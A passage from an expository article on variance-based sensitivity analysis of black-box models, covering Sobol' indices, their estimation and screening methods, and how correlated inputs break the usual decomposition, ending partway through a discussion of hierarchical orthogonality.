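# Sensitivity analysis of black-box models and the problem of dependent inputs

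## What sensitivity analysis asks of a model

Sensitivity analysis studies how a model's output depends on its inputs and, in its statistical form, how much each input contributes to the output's uncertainty. A model here is any function f that turns a list of inputs into a number, such as a program that simulates a river or a predictor that a learning algorithm has fitted to data. Analysts call a model a black box when they can run it but cannot work out its behaviour from its inner workings. *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* (Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023) also applies the term to models whose workings can be inspected but are too complex for a person to follow. The field grew out of the statistical design of experiments. *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues) dates its beginnings to the 1970s and 1980s, when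 computers became widely available for modelling.

### The steps of an uncertainty study

Most industrial simulators are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same output. The uncertainty is in the inputs, as Pasanisi and Dutfoy point out in their account of engineering practice, and it carries through to the simulator's predictions. Engineers deal with it in a standard sequence of steps. Baudin, Dutfoy and colleagues (2015), in *OpenTURNS*, describe these steps for an open-source package that the French electricity company EDF developed with Airbus and other partners, and illustrate them with a small model of a river beside a dyke.

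The analyst starts by specifying the model, its inputs and the feature of the output that matters, such as its mean, its spread or the probability that it exceeds a threshold. In the river example the output is the greatest height of the water in a year:

H = ( Q / ( B · K_s · √((Z_m − Z_v) / L) ) )^0.6

Q is the largest flow of the year, K_s is the friction coefficient of the river bed, Z_m and Z_v are the levels at the upstream and downstream ends, and L and B are the length and width of the stretch. With a flow of 1,013 cubic metres per second, a friction coefficient of 30, a width of 300 metres and a drop of 5 metres over 5,000 metres, the formula gives a height of about 2.1 metres.

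The analyst next needs a probability distribution for the inputs, either fitted to measurements or obtained from experts. Prieur (2023), in *Uncertainty quantification in numerical models, with a focus on Sensitivity Analysis*, distinguishes two reasons for needing one. Some inputs, such as weather, are random, while others, such as the shape of a seabed, are fixed but known only roughly. In the second case, the distribution describes the modeller's uncertainty about the input.

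The third step propagates the uncertainty to the output. The simplest way is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws many sets of inputs from the distribution, runs the model on each, and examines the spread of the results. *Metamodel-based methodology for uncertainty propagation and global sensitivity analysis* (2026), a study of the mudflows that follow the collapse of a mine-waste dam, uses Monte Carlo because it requires no changes to the simulator's code and the runs can go in parallel. Where a single run is slow, analysts fit a metamodel, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator, and sample from that instead, as the dam study also does.

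The analyst's last step is to divide the variation of the output among the inputs. This step is sensitivity analysis proper, and it requires a measure of variation.

### Variance, conditional expectation and correlation

The usual measure is the variance, the average squared distance of a quantity from its mean. For example, suppose a model has two inputs, x1 and x2, each a switch that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its output is Y = 2·x1 + x2. If the switches are independent, Y takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often. Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25) / 4 = 1.25.

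Now suppose the analyst learns x1. The conditional expectation of Y given x1, written E[Y | x1], is the average output over the cases that share that value of x1. Here it is 0.5 when x1 = 0 and 2.5 when x1 = 1. It is also the best prediction of Y from x1 alone, in the sense that no other prediction has a smaller average squared error. Both predictions lie at a distance of 1 from the overall mean, so the conditional expectation has variance 1. The rest of the uncertainty comes from x2 and has variance 0.25, whichever value x1 takes. The two parts add up to 1.25, and an identity of this form holds for every model and every distribution with finite variance:

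Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | x1]) + E[Var(Y | x1)]

Prieur reaches the identity by asking how much less the output would vary if the analyst knew the value of one input. The reduction may depend on that value, so one averages it over the input's possible values. In the example, knowing x1 removes 80% of the variance, and knowing x2 removes 20%. These shares are the first-order Sobol' indices of the two inputs.

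Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Covariance is the same measure before scaling, the average product of their deviations from their means. If the two switches agree three times out of four, each is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, but their correlation is now 0.5. The formula for Y has not changed, yet its variance rises from 1.25 to 1.75 because the extreme outputs 0 and 3 have become more common. The conditional expectation of x2 when x1 = 1 also rises, from 0.5 to 0.75, so a prediction of Y from x1 now includes an amount that enters the formula through x2.

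### Local and global analysis

Local analysis, an older approach, does not require a distribution over the inputs. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, describe it as the study of small perturbations around nominal input values. The analyst computes the partial derivative of the output with respect to each input at one chosen point, which can take little computation even for models with many inputs. But a derivative describes the model only near that point. For f = x², the derivative is zero at x = 0, though the output varies a good deal when x follows a normal distribution.

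Global analysis, which dates from the late 1980s, lets all inputs vary over their whole range. Prieur reports three rankings of the 74 parameters of a model of the Ligurian Sea ecosystem, one by local derivative and two by global indices. Together, the three top-eight lists contain twelve different parameters. The rankings disagree partly because a raw derivative depends on the units in which a parameter is expressed. A drawback of global analysis is that its results depend on the distribution of the inputs as well as on f.

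### The model, the joint law and the data-generating process

Much confusion in this subject comes from mixing up the model, the joint law and the data-generating process. The model is the function f. The joint law is the probability distribution of all the inputs together, including their dependence. The data-generating process is the real mechanism that produces the inputs and the quantity that f is supposed to predict. For the dyke, that mechanism is the actual river, and the formula is a crude simplification of its hydraulics. Software for uncertainty studies often enforces part of this separation. *The Gaussian process modelling module in UQLab* (2017) describes one example, *UQLab*, a framework from ETH Zürich with separate components for model, input and analysis.

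Razavi and colleagues similarly distinguish interaction, which is a property of the model f, from correlation, which is a property of the inputs' joint distribution and does not depend on the model. The product x1·x2 has an interaction whatever distribution the inputs have, because the effect of changing one input depends on the value of the other.

With a simulator, the analyst chooses the joint distribution of the inputs. For example, two EDF publications co-authored by Bertrand Iooss use the same river formula but give its main inputs different distributions.

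| Input | Baudin and colleagues | Iooss and Lemaître |
|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient K_s | normal, mean 30, standard deviation 7.5, cut off below 0 | normal, mean 30, standard deviation 8, cut off below 15 |
| Downstream level Z_v (m) | triangular, 47.6 to 52.4, peak at 50.5 | triangular, 49 to 51, peak at 50 |
| Upstream level Z_m (m) | triangular, 52.5 to 57.7, peak at 54.9 | triangular, 54 to 56, peak at 55 |
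| Dependence | Z_v and Z_m correlated at 0.7 | all inputs independent |

The last row matters because the formula uses only the difference between the two levels. Under the distribution used by Baudin and colleagues, that difference has a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 0.8 metres. Without the correlation, and with everything else unchanged, it would be about 1.45 metres. The ranges also matter. Iooss and Lemaître ran a quick screening of their inputs, found that Z_m had no influence on their outputs, and fixed it at 55. That result applies to f together with a distribution that keeps Z_m within a metre of 55. Baudin and colleagues give Z_m a standard deviation more than two and a half times as large, so the result would need rechecking there.

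Inputs can depend on one another for ordinary reasons. Prieur mentions a vineyard model that originally described the soil by its percentages of clay, sand and silt, which must sum to 100, so any two determine the third. Dependence can also appear in inputs that started out independent. For a simulator of snow avalanches, the modellers drew 100,000 sets of inputs and kept the 6,152 whose simulated avalanche was large enough and stopped within the path. In those sets, inputs that had been uncorrelated had a correlation of 0.31. Yet most applied work assumes independence. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) attributes this partly to simpler estimation and partly to the lack of a proper framework for dependent inputs.

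For a trained model, the data-generating process, not the analyst, determines the joint distribution of the inputs (which machine-learning researchers call features). Nobody knows this distribution exactly, so the analyst has to estimate it from a sample. The same process also supplied the examples from which the learning algorithm built f, which makes it easy to read a statement about f as a statement about the world.

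Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, illustrate the difficulty using the grades of Portuguese school students. A linear model predicts the mathematics grade from the grade in Portuguese, with a slope of 0.77 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. If the model's assumptions hold, a researcher can interpret the slope directly as the strength of the association between the two grades. A neural network that uses all the recorded attributes predicts better, with a mean squared error on new data of 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the linear model. But no single weight in the network corresponds to anything about students. The researcher has to study the function as a whole by feeding it inputs and examining the outputs, and then decide whether the results describe the network or the students.

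### What an index is for

A sensitivity index is a number attached to an input, and people want such numbers for several reasons.

One aim of sensitivity analysis, called factor prioritisation, is to rank inputs by how much it would help to know them better. If a measurement campaign can settle the true value of only one input, the analyst wants the one whose value would bring the largest expected fall in output variance. The aim of factor fixing is to find inputs that the analyst can set anywhere in their range without noticeably changing the output, so that later studies can leave them out. An input that ranks low for prioritisation may still be unsafe to fix. In the model x1·x2, for example, where the two inputs are independent with mean zero, learning x1 leaves the best prediction of the output at zero, but fixing x1 far from zero makes the output much more variable than fixing it near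 zero.

The other two purposes became prominent with trained models. An auditor wants to know how f behaves, for instance whether a lender's scoring model responds to an applicant's postcode. A scientist wants to learn about the phenomenon behind the data. Freiesleben and colleagues complain that research on interpretable machine learning often conflates these two goals. The difference is clearest when f predicts badly, because a scientist then learns little about the phenomenon from f, even though an audit still describes f correctly.

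Existing methods seldom come with a statement of which of these purposes they suit. Razavi and colleagues say the field's most pressing problem is that sensitivity analysis is defined more by method than by purpose. The problem is worse in machine learning because, as Scholbeck and colleagues note, the field has no definition of true feature importance against which to check a score. In an example from *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024), two common methods both place humidity among the six most important features of one data set but disagree on the ranking. Without a stated purpose, we cannot say that either ranking is wrong.

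### Two examples

Two small models can illustrate most of the disagreements about dependent inputs. In both, x1 and x2 are standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.5.

The two-input sum f = x1 + x2 has variance 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. The variances of x1 and x2 contribute one unit each, and their covariance contributes the third, which would vanish if the inputs were independent. The formula treats the inputs alike, so any sensible rule will give them equal credit, but this does not determine how much. An analyst who learns that x1 = 1 should predict an output of 1.5, because x1 adds 1 directly and x2 is probably above its mean as well, which adds 0.5. If x1 receives credit for that extra 0.5, x2 should receive the same credit, and the covariance may then be counted twice. A rule could also split the third unit between the inputs, leave it out, or report it separately as belonging to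 neither.

In the unused-input example, f = x1. The analyst has values for x2, but x2 does not appear in the formula, so changing it while holding x1 fixed never changes the output. But someone who observes only x2 and finds that x2 = 1 should raise their prediction of the output from 0 to 0.5.

In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) define several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant, and in this example x2 is irrelevant in only some of them. It is functionally irrelevant because f does not depend on it, and conditionally irrelevant because it adds no information about the output once x1 is known. It is marginally relevant, however, because x2 and the output are statistically dependent. We cannot tell from f and the joint law whether x2 is causally relevant to the real outcome, since that depends on what would happen in the world if someone intervened on x2.

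The distinction matters outside mathematics. Suppose that x2 is a protected attribute such as age and f is a score that decides who gets a loan. The model satisfies a rule that forbids it to use age, but it violates demographic parity, a fairness criterion that requires the score to be statistically independent of the attribute. An index for x2 must be either zero or nonzero, and the lender, the regulator and the applicant may have reasons to want different answers.

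## Dividing output variance among independent inputs, from 1948

Most of these disagreements disappear when the inputs are independent. An input that f ignores then carries no information about the output, so the lender, the regulator and the applicant can all accept an index of zero for it. The two-input sum has no covariance to divide between the inputs. More generally, the output variance splits in exactly one way into parts for single inputs and parts for groups of inputs.

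### Hoeffding's decomposition

Analysis of variance, or ANOVA, divides the variation of a quantity among the factors that influence it. Owen (2012), in *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, traces it to a 1923 article by Fisher and Mackenzie, for factors that take a limited number of levels, and credits Wassily Hoeffding with extending it to functions of continuous variables. Hoeffding's 1948 paper, *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, studied estimates that average a function over every way of choosing a few observations from a sample. He assumed that the observations were independent, which is ordinary for a random sample but a much stronger assumption for the inputs of a simulator or the features of a data set.

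The decomposition writes f as a constant plus one term for each input, each pair and each larger group. With two inputs it has four terms:

f(x1, x2) = f_∅ + f_1(x1) + f_2(x2) + f_12(x1, x2)

The constant f_∅ is the mean output, E[Y]. The term f_1 = E[Y | x1] − E[Y] is the amount by which knowing x1 shifts the best prediction of the output, and f_2 does the same for x2. The pair term is whatever remains:

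f_12 = E[Y | x1, x2] − E[Y | x1] − E[Y | x2] + E[Y]

The mean comes back with a plus sign because f_1 and f_2 have each subtracted it once. Larger groups follow the same pattern of alternating signs, known as inclusion-exclusion. Da Veiga (2021), in *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects*, gives the general formula for a group A, where |A| is the number of inputs in the group and the sum runs over all its subsets B, including the empty one and A itself:

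f_A = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) · E[Y | x_B]

These terms add up to f for any joint distribution of the inputs. In the sum over all groups, every conditional expectation cancels except the one given all the inputs, which is f.

When the inputs are independent, each term also averages to zero over any one of its own inputs while the others stay fixed. For example, averaging f_12 over x1 turns E[Y | x1, x2] into E[Y | x2] and E[Y | x1] into E[Y], so the four parts cancel. But E[Y | x1] averages to E[Y] only if x1 has the same distribution whatever value x2 takes. If x2 held information about x1, the average could differ from E[Y], and the parts would no longer cancel.

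The terms for any two different groups are therefore uncorrelated. At least one input, say x_j, must belong to one group, A, but not to the other, B. If we average the product f_A · f_B over x_j with all the other inputs fixed, f_B stays constant because it does not depend on x_j, and f_A averages to zero, so the product does too. This step also requires independence, so that fixing the other inputs does not change the distribution of x_j.

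The variance of a sum equals the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. Here all the covariances are zero. If V_A stands for the variance of f_A, then

Var(Y) = Σ V_A

where the sum runs over all non-empty groups. The identity holds for any f whose output has finite variance, however irregular the function. Mazo (2026), in *A new paradigm for global sensitivity analysis*, adds that the terms are unique: no other functions of the same groups add up to f and have the zero-average property. All of this depends on independence, a requirement that *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) calls a major limitation of the importance measures built on the identity.

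### Sobol' indices

The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' reached the same decomposition in 1969 while working on numerical integration. According to Owen, Hoeffding broke f down by averaging, whereas Sobol' expanded f in simple step-shaped functions and grouped the terms that involved the same variables. *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (Sobol', 1990) applied the decomposition to sensitivity. An English translation followed in 1993.

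The Sobol' index of a group A of inputs is S_A = V_A / Var(Y). For a single input, this is the first-order index from the previous section. For two or more inputs, it is a higher-order index that measures their interaction. The indices are nonnegative and add up to 1. There are 2^d − 1 of them for d inputs, or more than a million when d is 20, so analysts seldom compute the full set.

They usually report a total index for each input as well, which is the sum of the indices of every group that contains it. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, cites his own 1990 article and a 1996 article by Homma and Saltelli for the pair of measures. Under independence, the total index of x_i, written T_i, has a second expression, in which x_−i stands for all the inputs except x_i:

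T_i = E[Var(Y | x_−i)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of variance that remains, on average, once every input except x_i is known. The two expressions agree because Var(E[Y | x_−i]) is the sum of V_A over the groups without x_i, so the remaining variance is the sum over the groups that contain x_i. This argument relies on the additive split of variance, and therefore on the inputs being independent.

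The total index of x_i is at least as large as its first-order index, because it also includes higher-order indices, which cannot be negative. The two are equal when x_i takes part in no interaction. If no inputs interact, the first-order indices add up to 1. Otherwise they add up to less than 1 and the total indices add up to more than 1, because each interaction's share of the variance is counted in the total index of every input involved. Owen shows that the sum of the total indices is the mean dimension of f, which is the average size of the groups in the decomposition, weighted by their variance. The mean dimension summarizes in one number how far a model departs from a sum of one-input functions, and *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension* (2020) applies it to a neural network classifier.

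The function f = x1 + x2 + x1·x2, with independent standard normal inputs, is simple enough to decompose by hand. The mean output is zero. Given x1, the averages of x2 and x1·x2 are both zero, which leaves f_1 = x1. By symmetry f_2 = x2, and the pair term is f_12 = x1·x2. Each term has variance 1, so the output has variance 3, and the two first-order indices and the interaction index are each 1/3. Each total index is 2/3. Mazo analyzes a more general version of this function for correlated normal inputs, and his formulas give the same values when the correlation is zero.

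The split depends on the inputs' distributions even when the inputs are independent. Suppose x2 has mean 1 instead of 0, while the formula and both variances stay the same.

| | x2 has mean 0 | x2 has mean 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Term for x1 | x1 | 2·x1 |
| Term for x2 | x2 | x2 − 1 |
| Term for the pair | x1·x2 | x1·(x2 − 1) |
| Variance of the output | 3 | 6 |
| First-order index of x1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
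| First-order index of x2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Index of the pair | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Total index of x1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Total index of x2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Changing the mean of x2 has doubled the first-order index of x1. The product x1·x2 now acts partly as a second copy of x1, and the decomposition assigns that part to x1 alone. So an interaction term in the decomposition need not match the product term in the formula.

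Factor prioritisation requires the first-order index, and factor fixing requires the total index. Sobol′ proved bounds on the error from fixing an input. This error is the mean squared difference between f and its simplified version, divided by Var(Y), so replacing f by its mean gives an error of 1. The error is at least the input's total index, whatever value the analyst fixes the input at. If the analyst draws that value at random from the input's own distribution, the error is less than three times the total index with probability at least one half.

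In the worked example (with both means zero), fixing x2 at a value c gives an error of 2(1 + c²)/3. At c = 0 this is 2/3, the lower bound. At c = 1 it is 4/3, so the simplified model predicts worse than a constant would. An input with a total index of 0.01 can be fixed at almost any typical value with little error.

Sobol′ also tried the indices on a product of eight factors, in which the first two inputs matter much more than the other six. The first two have first-order indices of 0.329 each, the other six have 0.021 each, and the interaction between the first two accounts for 0.110 of the variance. The first-order indices add up to about 0.78, and interactions account for the remaining 0.22. The same formula implies a total index of about 0.50 for each of the first two inputs, about 1.5 times its first-order index.

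### Estimating the indices from model runs

The formulas above contain conditional expectations, which a black box does not output. Sobol′ regarded the definition of the indices as fairly obvious and thought the real advance of his 1990 article was an algorithm that estimates them from values of f alone. The algorithm compares runs of the model that share some input values and differ in the rest, without constructing the terms f_A.

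In the version now common, the analyst draws two independent tables of random inputs, A and B, each with n rows and d columns. Each row is one complete set of inputs. For each input x_i, the analyst then makes a mixed table by copying A and replacing its column i with column i of B. The model runs once on every row of A, B and the d mixed tables, for a total of n(d + 2) runs.

A row of A and the matching row of the mixed table agree in every input except x_i. The difference between their outputs therefore comes from x_i alone, either directly or through its interactions. Half the average squared difference estimates the numerator of the total index:

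T_i ≈ (1 / 2n) · Σ (output from A − output from the mixed table)² / Var(Y)

The formula has a factor of one half because the mean squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice its variance. Practitioners usually call it Jansen's formula. Sobol′ cites a 1994 article by Jansen, Rossing and Daamen and a 1982 article by Šaltenis and Dzemyda for it.

Suppose one row of A in the worked example is (1, 0.5), which gives an output of 2, and the matching row of B is (0, −1). The mixed row for x1 is (0, 0.5), which gives an output of 0.5. The outputs differ by 1.5, so this row contributes 1.5²/2 = 1.125. Over many rows the contributions average 2, and dividing by the output variance of 3 gives the total index of 2/3. The contributions have a standard deviation of about 5.1, so with n = 1,000 the standard error of the index is about 0.05, even if the analyst knows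 the output variance exactly.

The same runs also give the first-order index. A row of B and the matching row of the mixed table share only x_i. Given x_i, their outputs are independent and have the same expected value, E[Y | x_i], so their covariance equals Var(E[Y | x_i]). To estimate the index, the analyst multiplies the two outputs row by row, averages the products, subtracts the square of the estimated mean and divides by the variance of Y.

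Owen shows that the squared-difference estimate of the numerator is unbiased, while the product estimate is too low on average by the variance of the estimated mean, which matters when the true index is small. The product estimate also loses accuracy when the mean output is large, so Sobol′ suggests first subtracting a rough value of the mean from f. He also proves that the product estimate has a smaller sampling variance than a squared-difference estimate for the variance explained by a group of inputs, but a larger one for the total index. He therefore recommends using each where it is more accurate. He adds that the estimates usually converge faster with evenly spread sequences of points than with random ones.

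*Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues, 2020) tested whether more than two starting tables would help. On test functions with known answers, the two-table design estimated the total index better than designs with more tables. Concentrating the runs on the most important inputs improved the estimates further.

The column swap requires independent inputs because each mixed row combines a value of x_i from one draw with values of the other inputs from another. Such a row is as typical as any row of A if the inputs are independent, but otherwise it may be a combination that their joint distribution makes rare or impossible. The same caution applies to permutation importance, which scores an input to a trained model by shuffling its column of the data.

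Isolating interactions takes more runs. Owen notes that directly estimating the variance of one k-input term takes 2^k runs for each random draw. When k is 6, his own estimator reduces this from 64 runs to 16. Even the basic design takes a lot of computing time when the simulator is slow. The 74-parameter model of the Ligurian Sea ecosystem would need 76,000 runs at n = 1,000.

### Screening with fewer runs

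When that is too many, analysts often begin with a cheaper method that Max Morris published in 1991, which aims only to separate influential inputs from negligible ones. Sadeghi and Matwin (2024), in *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods*, describe the procedure. The analyst divides the range of every input into a few levels, picks a starting point on the resulting grid and moves one input by a fixed step Δ. The change in output divided by Δ is an elementary effect of that input:

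EE_i = ( f(x1, …, x_i + Δ, …, x_d) − f(x1, …, x_d) ) / Δ

Repeating this from r starting points gives r effects for each input, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Campolongo and colleagues later added μ*, the mean of the effects' absolute values, so that positive and negative effects do not cancel.

In the worked example, the elementary effect of x1 is 1 + x2 for any step size. If x2 takes the values −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 at four starting points, the effects are −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Then μ is 1, μ* is 1.25 and σ is about 1.1. The large σ shows that the effect of x1 is not constant, but σ alone does not identify the cause, because an interaction with x2 and a curved response to x1 can both produce it.

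One efficient way to organise the steps is a radial design, in which the analyst starts from a random point and steps along each input in turn. Each starting point takes d + 1 runs, so ten of them for the Ligurian Sea model would take 750 runs. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* connects this design to the total index through Jansen's formula. If the step replaces x_i with a fresh random draw, half the squared change in output is one row's contribution to the estimate. Squaring the elementary effect before averaging therefore brings screening close to variance-based analysis.

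A related measure averages the squared partial derivative over the whole input space. *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures and their link with Sobol sensitivity indices* (2016) covers it alongside the total index. For independent standard normal inputs, this average is at least as large as the variance in the numerator of the total index, so a small value justifies fixing the input. In the worked example, the derivative with respect to x1 is 1 + x2, and its average square is 2, which equals that variance.

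Screening ranks inputs without giving their shares of variance, and for some tasks a ranking is enough. Sadeghi and Matwin trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits and used several sensitivity methods to rank the 784 pixels. With only the 84 top-ranked pixels available, the Morris measures led to the highest accuracy, although their sample setting was 50, compared with 300 for the Sobol' indices. The comparison tests the choice of pixels but cannot validate any division of variance, because neighbouring pixels are strongly dependent. One-at-a-time steps also assume independence in practice, because changing one input while holding the others fixed has to produce a combination that makes sense.

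### Measures that look beyond variance

The first-order index measures only how an input moves the mean of the output. If x1 and x2 are independent standard normal inputs, the index is therefore zero for x1 in the product x1·x2 from the previous section, although an engineer worried about extreme outputs would want to know the value of x1.

Distribution-based measures compare the whole distribution of the output before and after the analyst learns an input. Da Veiga gives their general form:

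E[ d(P_Y, P_(Y | x_i)) ]

Here P_Y is the distribution of the output, P_(Y | x_i) is its distribution given x_i, and d is any measure of the difference between two distributions. The average is over the values of x_i. If d is the squared difference between the two means, the average is Var(E[Y | x_i]), the numerator of the first-order index.

In 2007 Emanuele Borgonovo proposed using the area between the output's probability density and its density when x_i is fixed. Half of that area, averaged over x_i, is the measure δ_i, which lies between 0 and 1 and is zero only when the output and x_i are independent. Sobol' indices generally change under a monotonic transformation of the output, such as taking the logarithm of a positive quantity, but Sadeghi and Matwin point out that δ_i does not.

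The drawback of that stability is that δ depends on which outputs remain possible once an input is known, but not on how far apart they are. For the two independent switches of the previous section, with Y = 2·x1 + x2, the outputs 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, and learning the value of either switch rules out two of them. Both switches therefore have δ = 0.5, although x1 accounts for 80% of the variance and x2 for 20%.

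Estimating densities takes many runs, especially for groups of inputs. Kernel measures avoid it. A kernel k(u, u′) is a function that scores how similar two values are, for example one that equals 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, uses one kernel k for the input X and another, l, for the output Y:

HSIC(X, Y) = E[k(X, X′)·l(Y, Y′)] + E[k(X, X′)]·E[l(Y, Y′)] − 2·E[ E[k(X, X′) | X]·E[l(Y, Y′) | Y] ]

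The pair (X′, Y′) is an independent copy of (X, Y). Roughly, the formula tests whether runs with similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. More precisely, as Da Veiga explains, it is a squared distance between the joint distribution of X and Y and the distribution they would have if independent. All its parts are plain averages over pairs of runs.

The kernels determine which kinds of dependence HSIC can detect. With k(u, u′) = u·u′ and the same choice for l, HSIC reduces to the squared covariance of X and Y, which is zero for x1 in the product example. Characteristic kernels, which are sensitive to every feature of a distribution, also detect relations such as the one between x1² and Y², whose covariance in that example is 2. If both kernels are characteristic, HSIC is zero only if the input and the output are independent.

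Even so, none of these single-input measures can replace the total index. Let x1 and x2 be independent and equal to −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let the output again be their product. Knowing x1 alone leaves the output at −1 or 1 with equal probability, so δ and HSIC are zero for x1. But the total index of x1 is 1, so an analyst who fixed x1 because its HSIC was zero would make a serious mistake.

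To detect such cases, a distribution-based measure must be applied to groups of inputs, but most such measures have no counterpart to Hoeffding's theorem. Subtracting the single-input values of δ from the value for a pair does not reliably isolate the interaction, and there is no natural total to divide by. Da Veiga proved that two kernel-based indices do have an ANOVA decomposition. One is built on HSIC and the other on the same kernel distance between P_Y and P_(Y | x_i). With the kernel y·y′ for the output, the second reproduces the Sobol' indices exactly. Neither definition involves the joint distribution of the inputs, and an analyst can compute both indices for dependent inputs. But their decomposition into main effects and interactions requires independent inputs, as Hoeffding's does.

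## What goes wrong when inputs are correlated, and the first repairs, 1994 to 2015

The first-order and total indices are defined for any joint distribution of the inputs, so an analyst can still compute both when the inputs are correlated. But the indices no longer divide the output variance into separate shares. The two-input sum and the unused-input example, in which x1 and x2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5, show this.

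### Indices that no longer add up

With these inputs, the best prediction of x2 from x1 is 0.5·x1, and its error has variance 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. For f = x1 + x2, the conditional expectation E[Y | x1] is therefore 1.5·x1, which has variance 2.25. The output variance is 3, so the first-order index of x1 is 2.25/3 = 0.75. The total index of x1 uses the variance that remains when x2 is known. That variance comes only from the part of x1 that x2 does not predict and equals 0.75, so the total index is 0.75/3 = 0.25. By symmetry, x2 has the same two indices.

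The first-order indices add up to 1.5, and each is three times the corresponding total index. With independent inputs, the first-order indices cannot add up to more than 1, and none can exceed its total index.

In the unused-input example, f = x1 and the output variance is 1. The best prediction of the output from x2 is 0.5·x2, which has variance 0.25, so x2 has a first-order index of 0.25 even though f does not use it. Its total index is 0 because x1 fully determines the output. The input x1 has a first-order index of 1 but a total index of only 0.75, because x2 already accounts for a quarter of the variance.

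When the inputs to the sum have correlation ρ, each has a first-order index of (1 + ρ)/2 and a total index of (1 − ρ)/2.

| Correlation | Output variance | First-order index of each input | Total index of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Negative correlation is harder to notice, because it violates neither rule. The formula here only adds its inputs, yet its first-order indices add up to 0.5 and its total indices to 1.5, which would be clear evidence of a strong interaction if the inputs were independent.

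The argument breaks down because the terms of the decomposition are now correlated. The inclusion-exclusion formula still gives terms that add up to f, namely f_1 = 1.5·x1, f_2 = 1.5·x2 and f_12 = −0.5·(x1 + x2), but the pair term now only removes what the first two terms count twice. The variances of the three terms are 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which add up to 5.25 instead of 3, and negative covariances make up the difference. An analyst who defines the pair's contribution by subtraction, as 3 − 2.25 − 2.25, gets a variance of −1.5 and an interaction index of −0.5.

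In *Pick and Freeze estimation of sensitivity index for static and dynamic models*, Grandjacques, Delinchant and Adrot (2016) conclude that interaction loses its meaning when inputs are dependent. This is true of the interaction index but too strong as a claim about the function f, since a product such as x1·x2 contains an interaction whatever the joint distribution of the inputs.

Each index still has a clear meaning on its own. The first-order index is still the expected gain from learning one input, so it remains the right basis for choosing a single input to measure. In the unused-input example, if only x2 can be measured, measuring it removes a quarter of the variance. But the gains from measuring several inputs can no longer be added together.

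The total index still measures the uncertainty that remains once the other inputs are known. For two inputs, the first-order index of one and the total index of the other always add up to 1, because the law of total variance splits the output's variance into these two shares.

When inputs are correlated, a small total index no longer justifies fixing an input. *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2021) gives the usual advice that an analyst can fix an input at any value if its total index is small. For the sum with a correlation of 0.9, the total index of x1 is 0.05, but fixing x1 at its mean produces an error of 1/3.8, or about 0.26, of the output variance, and any other value produces a larger error. No value keeps the error below three times the total index, so the bound that Sobol' proved for independent inputs fails here. To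 achieve an error of 0.05, the analyst has to replace x1 with its best prediction from x2, which is 0.9·x2. Both inputs have a total index of 0.05, so an analyst who dropped both as negligible would lose the whole output.

### Hierarchical orthogonality

The earliest repair changed the decomposition. Hoeffding's terms must all be uncorrelated with one another, which is too strict a requirement when the inputs are correlated. In 1994 the statistician Charles Stone, who was studying regression with splines (smooth curves made of polynomial pieces), used a weaker condition that later authors call hierarchical orthogonality. It requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a strict subset of its own inputs. For example, f_12 must be uncorrelated with any function of x1 alone or of x2 alone, but f_1 and f_2 may be correlated.

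Giles Hooker's *Generalized Functional ANOVA Diagnostics* (2007) applied this condition to black-box functions through a constrained least-squares problem. Among all collections of functions g_A, one for each group A of inputs, the analyst looks for the one that minimises

E[ ( f(x) − Σ g_A(x_A) )² ]

subject to

E[ g_A(x_A) · h(x_B) ] = 0 for every strict subset B of A and every function h of x_B

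The expectations are taken over the inputs' joint distribution, which Hooker writes as a weight function inside an integral. If the weight is a product of separate densities, the solution is Hoeffding's decomposition. Without the constraints, the problem would have infinitely many solutions. For example, the term for the full group could equal f and all the others could be zero, with zero error. The constraints prevent this by excluding from each term whatever functions of smaller groups can explain.

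The constraints also tie the terms together. With two inputs, taking the conditional expectation of the decomposition given x1 removes f_12 and leaves

f_1(x1) = E[Y | x1] − E[Y] − E[ f_2(x2) | x1 ]

and the same holds with the inputs exchanged. Neither term is a plain average of f any more, because each depends on the other. One way to solve the pair of equations is to alternate between them. For the two-input sum, starting from f_2 = 0 gives f_1 = 1.5·x1. Putting that into the other equation gives f_2 = 0.75·x2, then f_1 = 1.125·x1, then f_2 = 0.9375·x2, and so on. Both coefficients approach 1. The solution is f_1 = x1, f_2 = x2 and f_12 = 0, which matches the formula. In the unused-input example, the term for x2 is zero.

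The match with the formula is special to sums. For the product x1·x2 with a correlation of 0.5, the solution is

- f_∅ = 0.5
- f_1 = 0.4·(x1² − 1)
- f_2 = 0.4·(x2² − 1)
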